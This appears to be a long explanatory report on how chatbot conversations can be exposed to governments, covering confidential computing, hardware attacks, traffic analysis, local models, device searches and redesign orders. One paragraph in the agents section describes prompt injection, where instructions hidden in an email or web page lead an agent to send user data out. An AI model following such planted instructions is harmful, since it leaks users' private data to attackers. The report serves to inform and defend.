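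Google claims to have removed human access even for "break glass" emergencies, when engineers would normally override the safeguards. If that's right, Google couldn't voluntarily disclose a conversation to save someone's life, a disclosure that OpenAI's policy allows.

Smaller companies offer similar services. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar checked one from Venice, an AI provider that sells itself on privacy. He verified part of the chain, but found that the attestation didn't cover the model's weights or the software that runs the model. It also couldn't show whether someone had added a key giving full control of the protected machine. Bednar still thought the service offered much more evidence than an ordinary promise. That seems fair, but the evidence falls far short of proving that nobody can read a chat.

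| System | What outsiders can inspect | What may still be logged | What the protection leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | All the programs, research tools, and live servers in a research mode | Limited operational data | Whatever an outside app or website receives |
| Google Private AI Compute | Fingerprints of the server programs, and a summary of an outside audit | Anonymous statistics and security signals | Gemini features that don't use the system |
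| Meta Private Processing | Programs, revocation lists and the identities of approved servers, for eligible researchers | Approved error messages, request identifiers, and processor and memory use | Web searches; Incognito Chat also has no images or saved history |
| Venice | Attestation evidence for part of the system | Possibly fragments of failed requests | The software that runs the model, and the weights |

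Researchers can learn much more from a published program than from its fingerprint. With a fingerprint, they can tell that Google has changed a program, but they need the program itself to find out what the change does. Meta's approach is somewhere in between, since it shows researchers its programs but not its models or system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a model.

These systems also cover only a small share of AI use. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device level privacy* lists Private AI Compute's first features as Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel phones, and summaries in the Recorder app. The ordinary Gemini app still keeps a record of chats for 18 months by default. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a design for business use that aims to protect the company's model as well as the customer's data,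 but the design won't protect any chats until Anthropic runs them on it.

### What the secrecy rests on

Confidential computing keeps chats private only if the provider's own software doesn't copy them. An attestation identifies the program on the server, but someone still has to read that program to check what it does with chats. Researchers also need to rebuild it from its source code and get the same fingerprint, or they can't be sure that they reviewed the program the provider runs. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security company that Meta hired, reports progress on this but says that full reproducibility remains difficult.

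The fingerprint also has to cover everything that can affect the program. When Trail of Bits examined Private Processing before launch, it found that the server loaded some settings after the chip had taken the fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those settings to load code that recorded every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. Meta fixed this by strictly checking the settings.

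This was one of 28 issues in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), which rated eight high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four, and chose to leave the other eight, all rated low or informational. Trail of Bits considered the findings gaps in implementation rather than flaws in the basic idea, and thought other companies were likely to repeat them. I think the first version of any such system probably has serious security flaws until outsiders have tested it.

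The audits also predate Incognito Chat, and Meta has changed the system since they were completed. Trail of Bits finished its review in August 2025, and NCC Group's *Meta Platforms WhatsApp Message Summarization Report* (2025) covers a feature that summarises unread messages.

The user's app has to make the checks properly. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp accepted whatever security patch level a server's firmware reported, when it should have checked AMD's signed certificate. An attacker could have passed off an old, vulnerable server as an updated one. Meta fixed this too. But Meta also writes the app, which handles the question before encrypting it. An altered app could copy the question without touching the protected server. If a government can lawfully order Meta to alter the app, such an order would bypass all the protections described above.

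Several signing keys must also stay secret. Anyone who obtained AMD's could make an ordinary server look like a protected one, although Meta's list of approved servers adds another obstacle. Meta doesn't try to defend against collusion with its hardware suppliers. Apple goes further on its Google-hosted servers by basing attestation for parts that could leak user data on at least two independent suppliers, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to fake it.

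Splitting trust between two suppliers helps less against a government with power over both. AMD, Intel, Nvidia, Google, Apple, Meta, Fastly and Cloudflare are all American companies, so splitting trust among them protects the trade official in Vienna much better against a dishonest company than against the United States.

### Attacks on the chips

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processors that these systems use or on closely related ones. All three need physical access to the server and control over its software.

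| Attack | Equipment cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Protected memory on Intel's older SGX system; a way to defeat attestation on AMD's |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | The attestation key of an Intel SGX machine |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Secret keys from newer Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including attestation keys |

TEE.fail is the most relevant of the three attacks because it works on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory, while the other two target DDR4. TEE.fail also showed that stolen attestation keys could undermine Nvidia's protection, making an AI program appear to run in a protected environment when it didn't. Meta and Google use AMD's technology, and Apple's expansion uses Intel's and Nvidia's. None of the three attacks targeted Apple's own chips.

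Intel and AMD said that their confidential computing products aren't meant to stop physical attacks, and AMD said it didn't plan to fix TEE.fail. That position is reasonable for a bank worried about a remote hacker, since physical security keeps strangers away from the servers. But it is inadequate for compelled access, because the provider that receives the order already has physical access to them.

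Even so, a provider couldn't use these attacks to answer an ordinary warrant. They can't recover a conversation that the server has already discarded, so someone would have to compromise a server before the conversation took place. The provider also couldn't easily route a suspect's chats to that server, because the relay and anonymous credentials hide who sent each request. It might have to compromise many servers and read many other people's chats to find the suspect's.

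The memory in Meta's GPUs isn't encrypted, and neither are the fast links between GPUs in the generation Meta describes. Meta relies partly on the chips' packaging, the speed of the connections and the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting them. A well-funded intelligence agency might overcome these practical obstacles. Nvidia's newer Blackwell platform supports encrypted links.

### Computing on encrypted text

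**Homomorphic encryption** would remove the need to trust a chip. The user's device encrypts the question and keeps the key, and the server runs the model on the encrypted text without decrypting it. Only the user can read the answer, which is also encrypted, so even a provider that stored everything could hand over only encrypted data. Hall, in *Keeping Chatbots From Leaking Your Data*, describes a framework from Duality Technologies that applies this to language models. The obstacle is speed. In *THOR*, a 2024 paper, Moon and colleagues took about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, with BERT, a language model from 2018. Without encryption, an ordinary GPU does this in a fraction of a second, and today's chatbots use vastly larger models. Faster methods have followed, but of the two approaches, large consumer services use only confidential computing for chatbots.

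### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone watching the network can learn about a conversation without breaking the encryption or asking the provider for anything. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words in each piece but not its size or timing.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or trained software to recognise a chosen topic from these patterns alone. They tested 28 language models, assuming 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For many of the models, the software found 5–20% of the conversations about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, with no false alarms. At that rate, an agency watching a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, would identify between 5 and 20 of those 100 without wrongly flagging any others.

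Real networks are messier, and the software has to be trained on each topic in advance. But an internet provider or intelligence agency could use this method to decide whose chats to seek by other means, and this monitoring would never appear in an AI company's transparency report.

The researchers tested three defenses: adding random padding, sending several pieces of text together, and inserting dummy data. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI added protections after the researchers contacted them.

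Confidential computing doesn't by itself stop an observer from seeing encrypted data travelling between the phone and the relay. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Review* (2025), the full Trail of Bits report, lists unmasked output size among its findings. Meta says it now hides the size of traffic between its main service and the programs that classify content, which stops its own staff from guessing the classification. An internet provider sees a different connection.

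### Where protection ends for agents

A web search is the simplest case of a model sending data out of the protected area. If the user with chest pain asks about a recent drug recall, Meta's model may write a search query, which goes in readable form to Meta's ordinary systems and then to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the query, and it limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. Users can see the exact queries or turn off web search.

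Up to 500 characters can therefore leave with each prompt, which is enough to identify someone if the query includes a rare illness and a small town. Meta says it instructs the model to include as little as possible, but it keeps its system prompts private, so outsiders can only look at the queries that come out.

An agent sends out much more data than a chatbot does, and confidential computing on the model's server doesn't protect that data once other services receive it. If a patient asks an agent to move her cardiology appointment, the clinic needs her name, date of birth and preferred time. Even if the model's server is perfectly protected, the clinic, her email provider and her calendar host still keep their own records of the task.

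Confidential computing would still help her, because the AI provider would no longer hold extracts from all three in one place.

Apple's new Siri uses Apple's Google-hosted servers for the most demanding tasks, including those in which the model uses tools. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) points out that what Apple calls "context", such as messages, email and schedules, is also "the raw data of your life". The more of it an agent can read, the more it could pass on to a restaurant, a shop or a website while doing what the user asked.

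An agent can also pass on data the user never meant to share. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them. Meta argues in its white paper that such attacks can't expose data to outsiders because features built on Private Processing don't share data with anyone else. Web search is already an exception, which is one reason Meta limits the number of queries. An agent that can send email or fill in forms gives an attacker many more ways to get data out. Attestation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the server would still be running the software Meta published.

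## What does running the model on one's own machine guarantee?

Running the model on one's own machine guarantees that no AI company can hand over the conversation, because none ever receives it. The user downloads the model's weights, and a program on the laptop or phone runs them. A US warrant, a Section 702 directive or a Chinese state security demand served on the model's maker would not produce the conversation. The user doesn't have to trust a company's promise to delete logs or a chip maker's signing key. The user can check that the model runs locally by turning off the Wi-Fi. If it still answers, it isn't using a server, though the program could upload the conversation later.

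But the conversation may still be on the machine, and authorities can search that instead.

### What stays on the machine

Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested what investigators could recover from three popular programs for running local models. Murtuza ran the same ten prompts on Windows and Linux, did a normal shutdown, and then searched the disk.

| Program and how the user ran it | Recovered from the main history files |
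|---|---|
| LM Studio, a desktop app | All the prompts and answers, with times and the model used |
| Ollama, from its command line | All the prompts, but no answers |
| Ollama, through another program | No prompts, though a detailed server log might contain them |
| llama.cpp, with the prompt in the launch command | All the prompts |
| llama.cpp, in interactive mode | Nothing |

LM Studio, the easiest program to use, left the most evidence. It also stores uploaded files and text extracted from documents, which can remain after the user deletes the chat or the original document. Even llama.cpp's interactive mode leaves prompts in the computer's memory while it runs, and the operating system sometimes writes memory to disk.

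Murtuza assumed that the suspect hadn't encrypted the disk. If a laptop is encrypted and switched off, investigators have to unlock it before they can read any of these files, so encryption probably matters more than the user's choice of program.

Copies can also leave the machine. A phone's cloud backup may include an app's saved chats. Apple can read iCloud backups unless the user has turned on Advanced Data Protection, so police could get a "local" chat from Apple. Many programs also send telemetry, automatic reports to the developer about crashes and use. Even without prompts, these reports can show that someone at a particular IP address ran a particular model one evening.

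If a local model searches the web or books a clinic appointment, the search company or clinic gets its own record, as it would with a hosted model.

Some assistants answer easy requests on the device and send hard ones to a server, often without asking each time. Apple's assistant works this way, although Private Cloud Compute protects what it sends. Ollama, best known for local models, also offers models that run on remote servers, so a chat in Ollama doesn't necessarily stay on the user's machine.

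### Seizing the device

Investigators have no provider to ask, so they need the user's device. The US Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police normally need a warrant to search a phone, even after an arrest.

The way a device unlocks can affect whether investigators can read what is on it, as an FBI search in January 2026 showed. Agents investigating a Pentagon contractor searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took devices including her iPhone and two laptops. Brodkin (2026) reports in *FBI stymied by Apple's Lockdown Mode after seizing journalist's iPhone* that they opened her work laptop by telling her to put her finger on its reader. By early February they still couldn't get into her iPhone, which was in Lockdown Mode, an Apple setting that turns off features attackers often exploit. If she had kept a local model's chat history on the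 work laptop, the agents could have read it.

Travellers have less protection. US Customs and Border Protection claims the power to search devices at the border without a warrant, and sometimes without any suspicion. Reason's *Border agents seized and copied an immigration policy critic's phone* (2026) reports that seven federal appeals courts never require a warrant for these searches, while two require one in at least some cases. In September 2025, agents at Boston's airport took the phone of Andrew Lattarulo, an immigration lawyer who criticises the government online. They copied everything on it and kept the phone for eight days. On 13 November 2026, a judge barred the government from looking through the copy for now, because Lattarulo was likely to prove that the agents had retaliated against him for his speech. That reasoning wouldn't help a traveller who can't show retaliation.

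Local inference can expose more of a traveller's chats to a border search. US Customs and Border Protection's 2018 directive limits officers to data stored on the device and requires them to disconnect it from the network first. Officers at the airport can therefore search a chat history saved on the device, but not most of the traveller's hosted chats.

### Can the authorities force someone to unlock it?

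In the United States, whether the government can force someone to reveal a passcode depends partly on the state. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and courts generally treat stating a passcode as testimony. They disagree about an exception, the **foregone conclusion doctrine**, which lets the government compel an act if it already knows what the act would reveal. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in *Fisher v. United States* (1976).

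State supreme courts disagree about what the police must already know for the exception to apply. New Jersey's (2020) and Illinois's (2023) required only that the police know the suspect has the passcode, which is usually easy to show. Indiana's (2020) also required them to know what files were on the phone. Pennsylvania's (2019) refused to apply the exception to passcodes at all. Indiana's test would protect a local chat history well, since police will rarely know what someone asked a model that ran offline.

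Fingerprints have weaker legal protection than passcodes because many courts treat them as physical evidence, like a blood sample. The federal appeals court that covers California took roughly this view of a thumbprint in 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. disagreed in January 2025, reasoning that a suspect who unlocks a phone with his thumb reveals that he controls it. Using a passcode with fingerprint unlocking turned off therefore gives a user the best legal protection.

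Under Article 434-15-2 of France's Penal Code, a person who refuses to hand over the key to encryption that may have helped someone commit a crime can face up to three years in prison and a €270,000 fine. France's highest court for criminal cases ruled in November 2022 that a phone's unlock code can count as such a key. There is some protection at an earlier stage, because the EU Court of Justice held in 2024 that police normally need approval from a court or independent authority before they access a phone's data.

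In China, Article 25 of the Counter-Espionage Law lets state security officers inspect people's devices with the same internal approval they need for a provider's data. The Criminal Procedure Law, as amended in 2018, forbids forced self-incrimination but also requires suspects to answer investigators' questions truthfully, so a suspect asked for a passcode has little legal basis for refusing.

### Notice without a company's lawyers

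The main legal benefit of running a model locally is that the user usually finds out about a search. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ's secret search of journalist's accounts omitted press law* describes how prosecutors secretly obtained months of emails, messages and files from the Google and Twitter accounts of Tim Burke, a Florida journalist. *Journalist Under Prosecution Sues Government For Seizing His Work* (Gosztola, 2026) reports that he sued on 22 September 2026 under the Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that restricts searches for journalists' materials. Someone whose laptop is seized in a raid, by contrast, knows about it without a provider telling them. However, a judge can authorise a covert search with delayed notice, and intelligence agencies can hack a device.

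Notice gives the user a chance to object before investigators read everything. Within a week, Natanson and the Post got a judge to stop the government's search. On 24 February the judge ruled that the court itself would examine the devices, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). The government had acknowledged having probable cause for only a small fraction of what it took. But the judge didn't return the devices at that stage, and agents had already opened the laptop.

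Natanson also had a newspaper's lawyers. Most people don't, but if they use a hosted service, the provider's lawyers may help contest a demand for their data. In November 2026, LinkedIn persuaded a federal appeals court that an order for journalists' records was too broad. The order covered 18 months in which the journalists had reported nearly 1,000 stories, and it would have exposed every confidential source they had contacted on LinkedIn. The court told the trial judge to narrow the order but refused to cancel it (Kunzelman, 2026, *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*). Users can't count on a company to contest an order this way. OpenAI, for example, answers most content requests, though it may have no good reason to object to many of them.

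A device search can also expose much more than AI chats. Natanson has said her contacts include more than 1,100 current and former government employees, according to *Judge doesn't trust DOJ with search of devices seized*. A warrant to OpenAI wouldn't have produced that list unless she had given it to ChatGPT.

Security is usually weaker too. A large provider has guarded buildings and staff who look for intruders, while a laptop can be stolen or infected through an email attachment. The user does get to decide how long to keep the history, but deleting it after learning of an investigation may be a crime.

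### How much capability does it cost?

The best downloadable models are only a few months behind the best hosted ones, but they need server hardware. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the downloadable model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

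Other measurements suggest a somewhat larger gap. In spring 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work.

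The gap also varies by task. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) summarises Moonshot's results, in which Kimi scored 65.7% on a test of work in a computer terminal, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of hard questions answered without tools, Kimi scored 39.4 against 65.8 for a closed model. On rebuilding entire programs, it scored 31.5 against 65.0.

Few people could run Kimi at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so storing each one at 16 bits, or two bytes, takes about 5.6 terabytes of memory. Compressing them to 4 bits each reduces that to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the same figures and concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has almost no chance of running it. Even the compressed parameters would fill 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Kimi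 uses only about 104 billion parameters for each piece of text it writes, but the rest must stay available because the next piece may need different ones.

The model sizes for the three personal devices below are rough examples of what fits comfortably.

| Machine | Model size (parameters) | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Measured lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with 8 GB of memory | 4 billion | 2 GB | No comparable figure |
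| Laptop with 16 GB | 14 billion | 7 GB | No comparable figure |
| Desktop with a 32 GB gaming card | 32 billion | 16 GB | 6–12 months in August 2025 |
| Server running Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | About 6 months |
| Server running Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | About 3 months |

The desktop figure comes from Epoch AI, which warned that the real lag might be longer because developers often optimise small models for particular benchmarks. The figure is also more than a year old. A model that runs on a laptop or phone will generally be weaker still, but some tasks don't need a stronger one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model on their phones, without a signal.

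### A journalist with a leaked file

Suppose a reporter has 300 pages of procurement records and transcripts of two interviews with the official who leaked them. She wants a model to build a timeline and find contradictions. The records come to roughly 200,000 tokens, the pieces of text a model reads.

| | Model on her laptop | Kimi on a rented server | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can access the text | The reporter | The reporter, and possibly the server's owner | The provider |
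| Who might receive a demand | The reporter | The server's owner or the reporter | The provider |
| Would she know? | Usually | Not if there is a gag order | Not if there is a gag order |
| Can the model read the whole file at once? | Probably not | Yes | Yes, with many of the strongest models |

On the laptop, she would probably have to feed in the records a few dozen pages at a time, because the model needs extra memory for all the text it reads. It could then easily miss a contradiction between page 12 and page 280. She would have to check its timeline against the documents, as she should with any model.

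Kimi can take in about a million tokens, so a rented server would solve the length problem. If she turns off chat history and erases the server that evening, its owner should have little more than billing and connection records. An order that arrives while she is working is more dangerous, because the owner could copy the server's disk or memory unless the server uses confidential computing. The Stored Communications Act probably protects her better here than it would if she used a chatbot, since the owner processes her data only on her behalf. She would need some technical skill, and the server could cost tens of dollars an hour.

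The hosted service would give her the best model with the least work, but the provider might keep the interviews. Even a zero data retention contract may not cover the strongest models.

She should keep the interviews on the laptop, with an encrypted disk, no fingerprint unlocking and no saved history. Removing the official's name from the leaked records wouldn't make them safe to upload to a hosted service, because only a few people may have had access to them. If the laptop model can't handle the records, the rented server is probably the best compromise. She can use the hosted service for published budgets and old news stories, as long as her questions don't reveal what she has.

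Running the model on a reporter's own machine won't protect her source from an investigation that starts at the source's workplace. In the Natanson case, the contractor was already under arrest six days before the FBI searched Natanson's home.

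## Can a government order a provider to change its system?

Some governments can order a provider to change its system, and the provider may have to keep the order secret. British law explicitly gives ministers this power, Chinese law is vague enough to include it, and US courts have never settled whether American law grants it. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* argues that authorities can't easily compel a provider to hand over conversations it can't read. That holds for past conversations, but a government could order the provider to make future ones readable.

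Four kinds of order are easy to confuse, partly because a government can combine them:

- **Hand-over:** give us the records you already have.
- **Monitoring:** record this user from now on.
- **Redesign:** build software that works differently, or send it to users.
- **Secrecy:** tell nobody.

The work needed to monitor a user depends on the service. An ordinary chatbot provider already saves chats, so police can return the next week with another order to hand them over. With zero data retention, the provider still receives the text in readable form and might only have to turn on logging for one account. With Incognito Chat, Meta can't read the text or easily tell whose it is. It could monitor someone only by changing the software on the server or in the app, so a monitoring order would also have to require that change.

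### What US courts can order

Monitoring orders are well established in the United States. Under the Wiretap Act, a judge can authorise interception for up to 30 days at a time if there is probable cause and ordinary investigative methods have failed or would probably fail. The judge can also direct a company to provide the "technical assistance necessary" for the interception. A provider that normally stores nothing could therefore have to start recording one customer's prompts.

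The Act requires "a minimum of interference" with the service, which limits the help a provider must give. In 2003, the federal appeals court that covers California rejected an order that made a company turn a car's emergency-call system into a listening device, because the people in the car couldn't have used the system to call for help while the FBI listened.

No US law clearly requires an AI company to design its system for wiretapping. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires this of telephone companies but exempts "information services", according to the text on govinfo, the US government's site for official documents. Its definition of that term covers "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" information, and a hosted model does nearly all of this. Even a telephone company doesn't have to decrypt a customer's call unless it provided the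 encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

US companies can usually remove their own ability to hand over user data. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer geofence warrants, as Pfefferkorn recounts.

### Apple, the FBI and Lavabit

Prosecutors who want a company to write new software have mainly relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record dialled numbers. The Court gave weight to the company's close connection to the matter, the small burden on the company and the FBI's need for its help.

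In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software for an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The software would have let the FBI make unlimited guesses at the passcode without the phone erasing its data. Apple refused. It argued that the All Writs Act didn't allow such an order, that the tool would endanger other customers, and that forcing it to write code violated its right to free speech. The FBI then paid someone else to get into the phone, and the Justice Department dropped the case in March.

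A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request in a drug case, partly because Congress had considered requiring companies like Apple to help but hadn't done so. No appeals court ruled on the question.

An AI provider might have a weaker case than Apple did. Apple no longer owned the phone, while a provider runs the server and takes part in every conversation, much as New York Telephone ran the lines. The provider's best argument would probably be the burden on other users, because if it can't tell users apart, it may have to expose everyone to reach the suspect.

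This problem arose in 2013, when the FBI wanted connection data for one customer of Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users. The customer was Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, the government demanded the private keys that protected every customer's traffic. Levison handed them over printed in tiny type across 11 pages. A judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He supplied one and then closed the company.

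An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014 because Levison hadn't properly raised his main objections in the lower court, so it didn't decide whether the government can demand a key that exposes every user in order to reach one. The same question would arise if prosecutors demanded a key that AMD or Apple uses to certify protected servers.

### Assistance to intelligence agencies

Section 702 directives are broadly worded. FISC (2023), a redacted opinion of the surveillance court, quotes one that required a company to immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary". Such assistance could plausibly include new software, and no public ruling defines the limits of the duty.

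A case involving Yahoo suggests the government has read other parts of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act broadly. In October 2016, Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built a program to search all its customers' incoming email for something US intelligence wanted. Later reports described a surveillance court order and said Yahoo had adapted its existing filters for spam and child abuse images. Yahoo called the original report misleading but did not explain exactly what it had done.

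This precedent matters for AI companies because many already run safety classifiers over every prompt. An agency might only have to ask them to check for one more pattern, and a court could regard that as a small burden.

### The UK's secret notice to Apple

The best-documented redesign order is the British **technical capability notice**, which the Home Secretary can give a company under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. It requires the company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants, and it can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judge who oversees surveillance must approve it. Authorities still need separate authorisation to get anyone's data.

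Foreign companies can receive these notices too. Chatbot providers are probably covered, because the definition of a telecommunications operator extends to services that help people create, manage or store communications.

In January 2025, the Home Office gave Apple a notice aimed at Advanced Data Protection, the optional setting that stops Apple from reading iCloud backups. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that court documents describe a demand to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable" and provide access under a warrant. The demand covered users worldwide.

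In February, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK. Apple lists ten kinds of data that lost the option of end-to-end encryption there, including backups, photos and notes. Others, such as health data and saved passwords, are still end-to-end encrypted by default. Liberty (2026), a campaign group also challenging the notice, cites an estimate of about 40 million iCloud users in the UK.

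Accounts differ on whether Apple obeyed. Computer Weekly says it withdrew the feature rather than comply, while Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks withdrawing it was effectively compliance. Martin seems right about new users in Britain, since Apple holds the keys to their backups and can answer a warrant. But Apple kept the feature everywhere else, so Britain didn't get the worldwide access it had demanded. If someone in Manchester starts running a local model today, Apple can read any chats included in their iCloud backup.

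Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears some national security cases. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), write that the British government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but they refused. The US government also objected to the notice because it could expose Americans' data. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the notice.

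The Home Office reportedly issued a second notice in September 2025, covering only British users. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that outsiders don't know whether "British" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. In October, the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a new claim in July 2026.

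On 19 November 2026, the tribunal publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that confirming it would damage national security, but the judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The notice's contents are still secret, although a government spokesperson said it "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help police and intelligence agencies.

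The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple questions whether the Act lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes too much with human rights. *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) supports the second argument. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights found that a Russian duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it would weaken security for everyone. The tribunal must take that judgment into account but doesn't have to follow it.

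New users in the UK still can't turn the setting on. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off to keep using iCloud, but as of 19 November Apple hadn't set a deadline.

Britain has also made it harder for companies to remove access before a notice arrives. Under the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, the Home Secretary can require a company to report planned changes in advance. The Home Office has said that this duty won't let it block a change, according to techUK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing*, but early warning still gives it time to prepare a notice. If the company asks for a review of the notice, it doesn't have to comply until the review ends, but the 2024 Act bars it from making certain changes during that time. A chatbot company that planned to adopt confidential computing in Britain could have to postpone it.

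### The European Union

EU law has no general equivalent of the British notice. The e-Evidence Regulation covers only stored data and doesn't require companies to decrypt it, so a government's power to order monitoring or redesign depends mostly on national law.

In 2020, a court in Cologne ordered Tutanota, a German encrypted email company, to build a way to copy one suspect's incoming messages before encrypting them for storage. Messages that the sender had already encrypted end to end stayed unreadable. A similar order to a chatbot provider might require it to copy prompts as they arrive. In March 2025, however, France's National Assembly rejected a plan to make encrypted messaging companies give investigators access.

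The European Commission's plans for police access to encrypted data don't yet oblige any company to redesign a product. EU rules let companies choose whether to scan messages for child abuse material, as Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* explains. Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026) reported Parliament's position on 9 July. Two weeks later, the EU extended the scheme until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The scheme concerns messages between people, so it wouldn't normally apply to a private conversation with a chatbot.

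*Podchasov* would also help companies resist a future EU redesign law, since every member state belongs to the European human rights system.

### China

Chinese police can directly order a provider to hand over logs. They can also demand "technical support", an undefined term that easily covers monitoring and probably covers redesigning the system. There is less doubt in terrorism cases, because the Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 explicitly requires internet companies to provide technical interfaces and decryption. In intelligence cases, officers don't need a separate secrecy order.

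The government may rarely need to order a redesign, because a regulator could refuse to approve the system in the first place. A company seeking approval for a chatbot whose conversations it couldn't read would have trouble explaining how it would report illegal use.

### What the defences achieve

| Defence | Hand-over | Monitoring | Redesign | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public software log | No effect | Exposes it if it needs new server software | Exposes a server version made for one user | Lets outsiders find evidence without being told |
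| Outside reviewers | No effect | Expose it if it needs new software | Expose it if they check every version | May have to keep quiet themselves |
| Keys split across countries | Can block access to encrypted records | No effect if the server reads the text | Can block it if a foreign keyholder refuses | Harder to keep, since more people know |
| Leaving the market | No effect on data the company keeps | Ends it for the service withdrawn | Can avoid it, at local users' expense | Users notice, but may not learn why |
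| Warrant canary | No effect | May hint at an order | May hint at an order | Exposes an order, if the law allows it |

Public software logs work best against a version aimed at one person. Meta could still release and log a new version for everyone, with code that copies user data hidden in a routine update. Outsiders would then have to find that code themselves. The log also doesn't cover the app on the phone.

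Outside reviewers can find such changes, but audits often happen only once, while the software keeps changing. British law also limits what reviewers can tell the public. The secrecy duty in the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* covers anyone "employed or engaged" for the company's business, which probably includes auditors it hires. An independent researcher who finds the same change in published code is freer to discuss it because nobody gave them the information in secret. Companies therefore have good reason to publish their code as well as pay for audits.

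Splitting signing keys across countries means no single government can order all the keyholders to cooperate. Suppose phones accepted new server software only with signatures from independent organisations in the United States, Switzerland and Japan. A US court could order the American organisation to sign but would have much less power over the others. The arrangement would be weaker if all three belonged to the same US company. It would also need protection against a government taking the simpler route of ordering a change to the phone app.

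Basing the whole company abroad mainly changes which government gives the orders. In 2021, at France's request, Swiss authorities made Proton, an encrypted email company in Geneva, record a climate activist's IP address, which it didn't normally do. Proton's encryption still protected the contents of his emails.

Leaving a market can protect users elsewhere, as Apple's decision did, but local users may end up with the weaker service the government wanted. Closing down completely, as Lavabit did, avoids giving them that weaker service, but a large AI company is unlikely to close over one order. A threat to leave a country is more credible from a company that does little business there.

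A **warrant canary** is a regular statement that a company has received no secret order of a certain kind. If an order arrives, the company stops making the statement and hopes people notice. Apple wrote in 2013 that it had never received an order under one section of the Patriot Act, but its next reports left that sentence out. Readers couldn't tell whether an order had arrived or Apple's lawyers had changed their minds.

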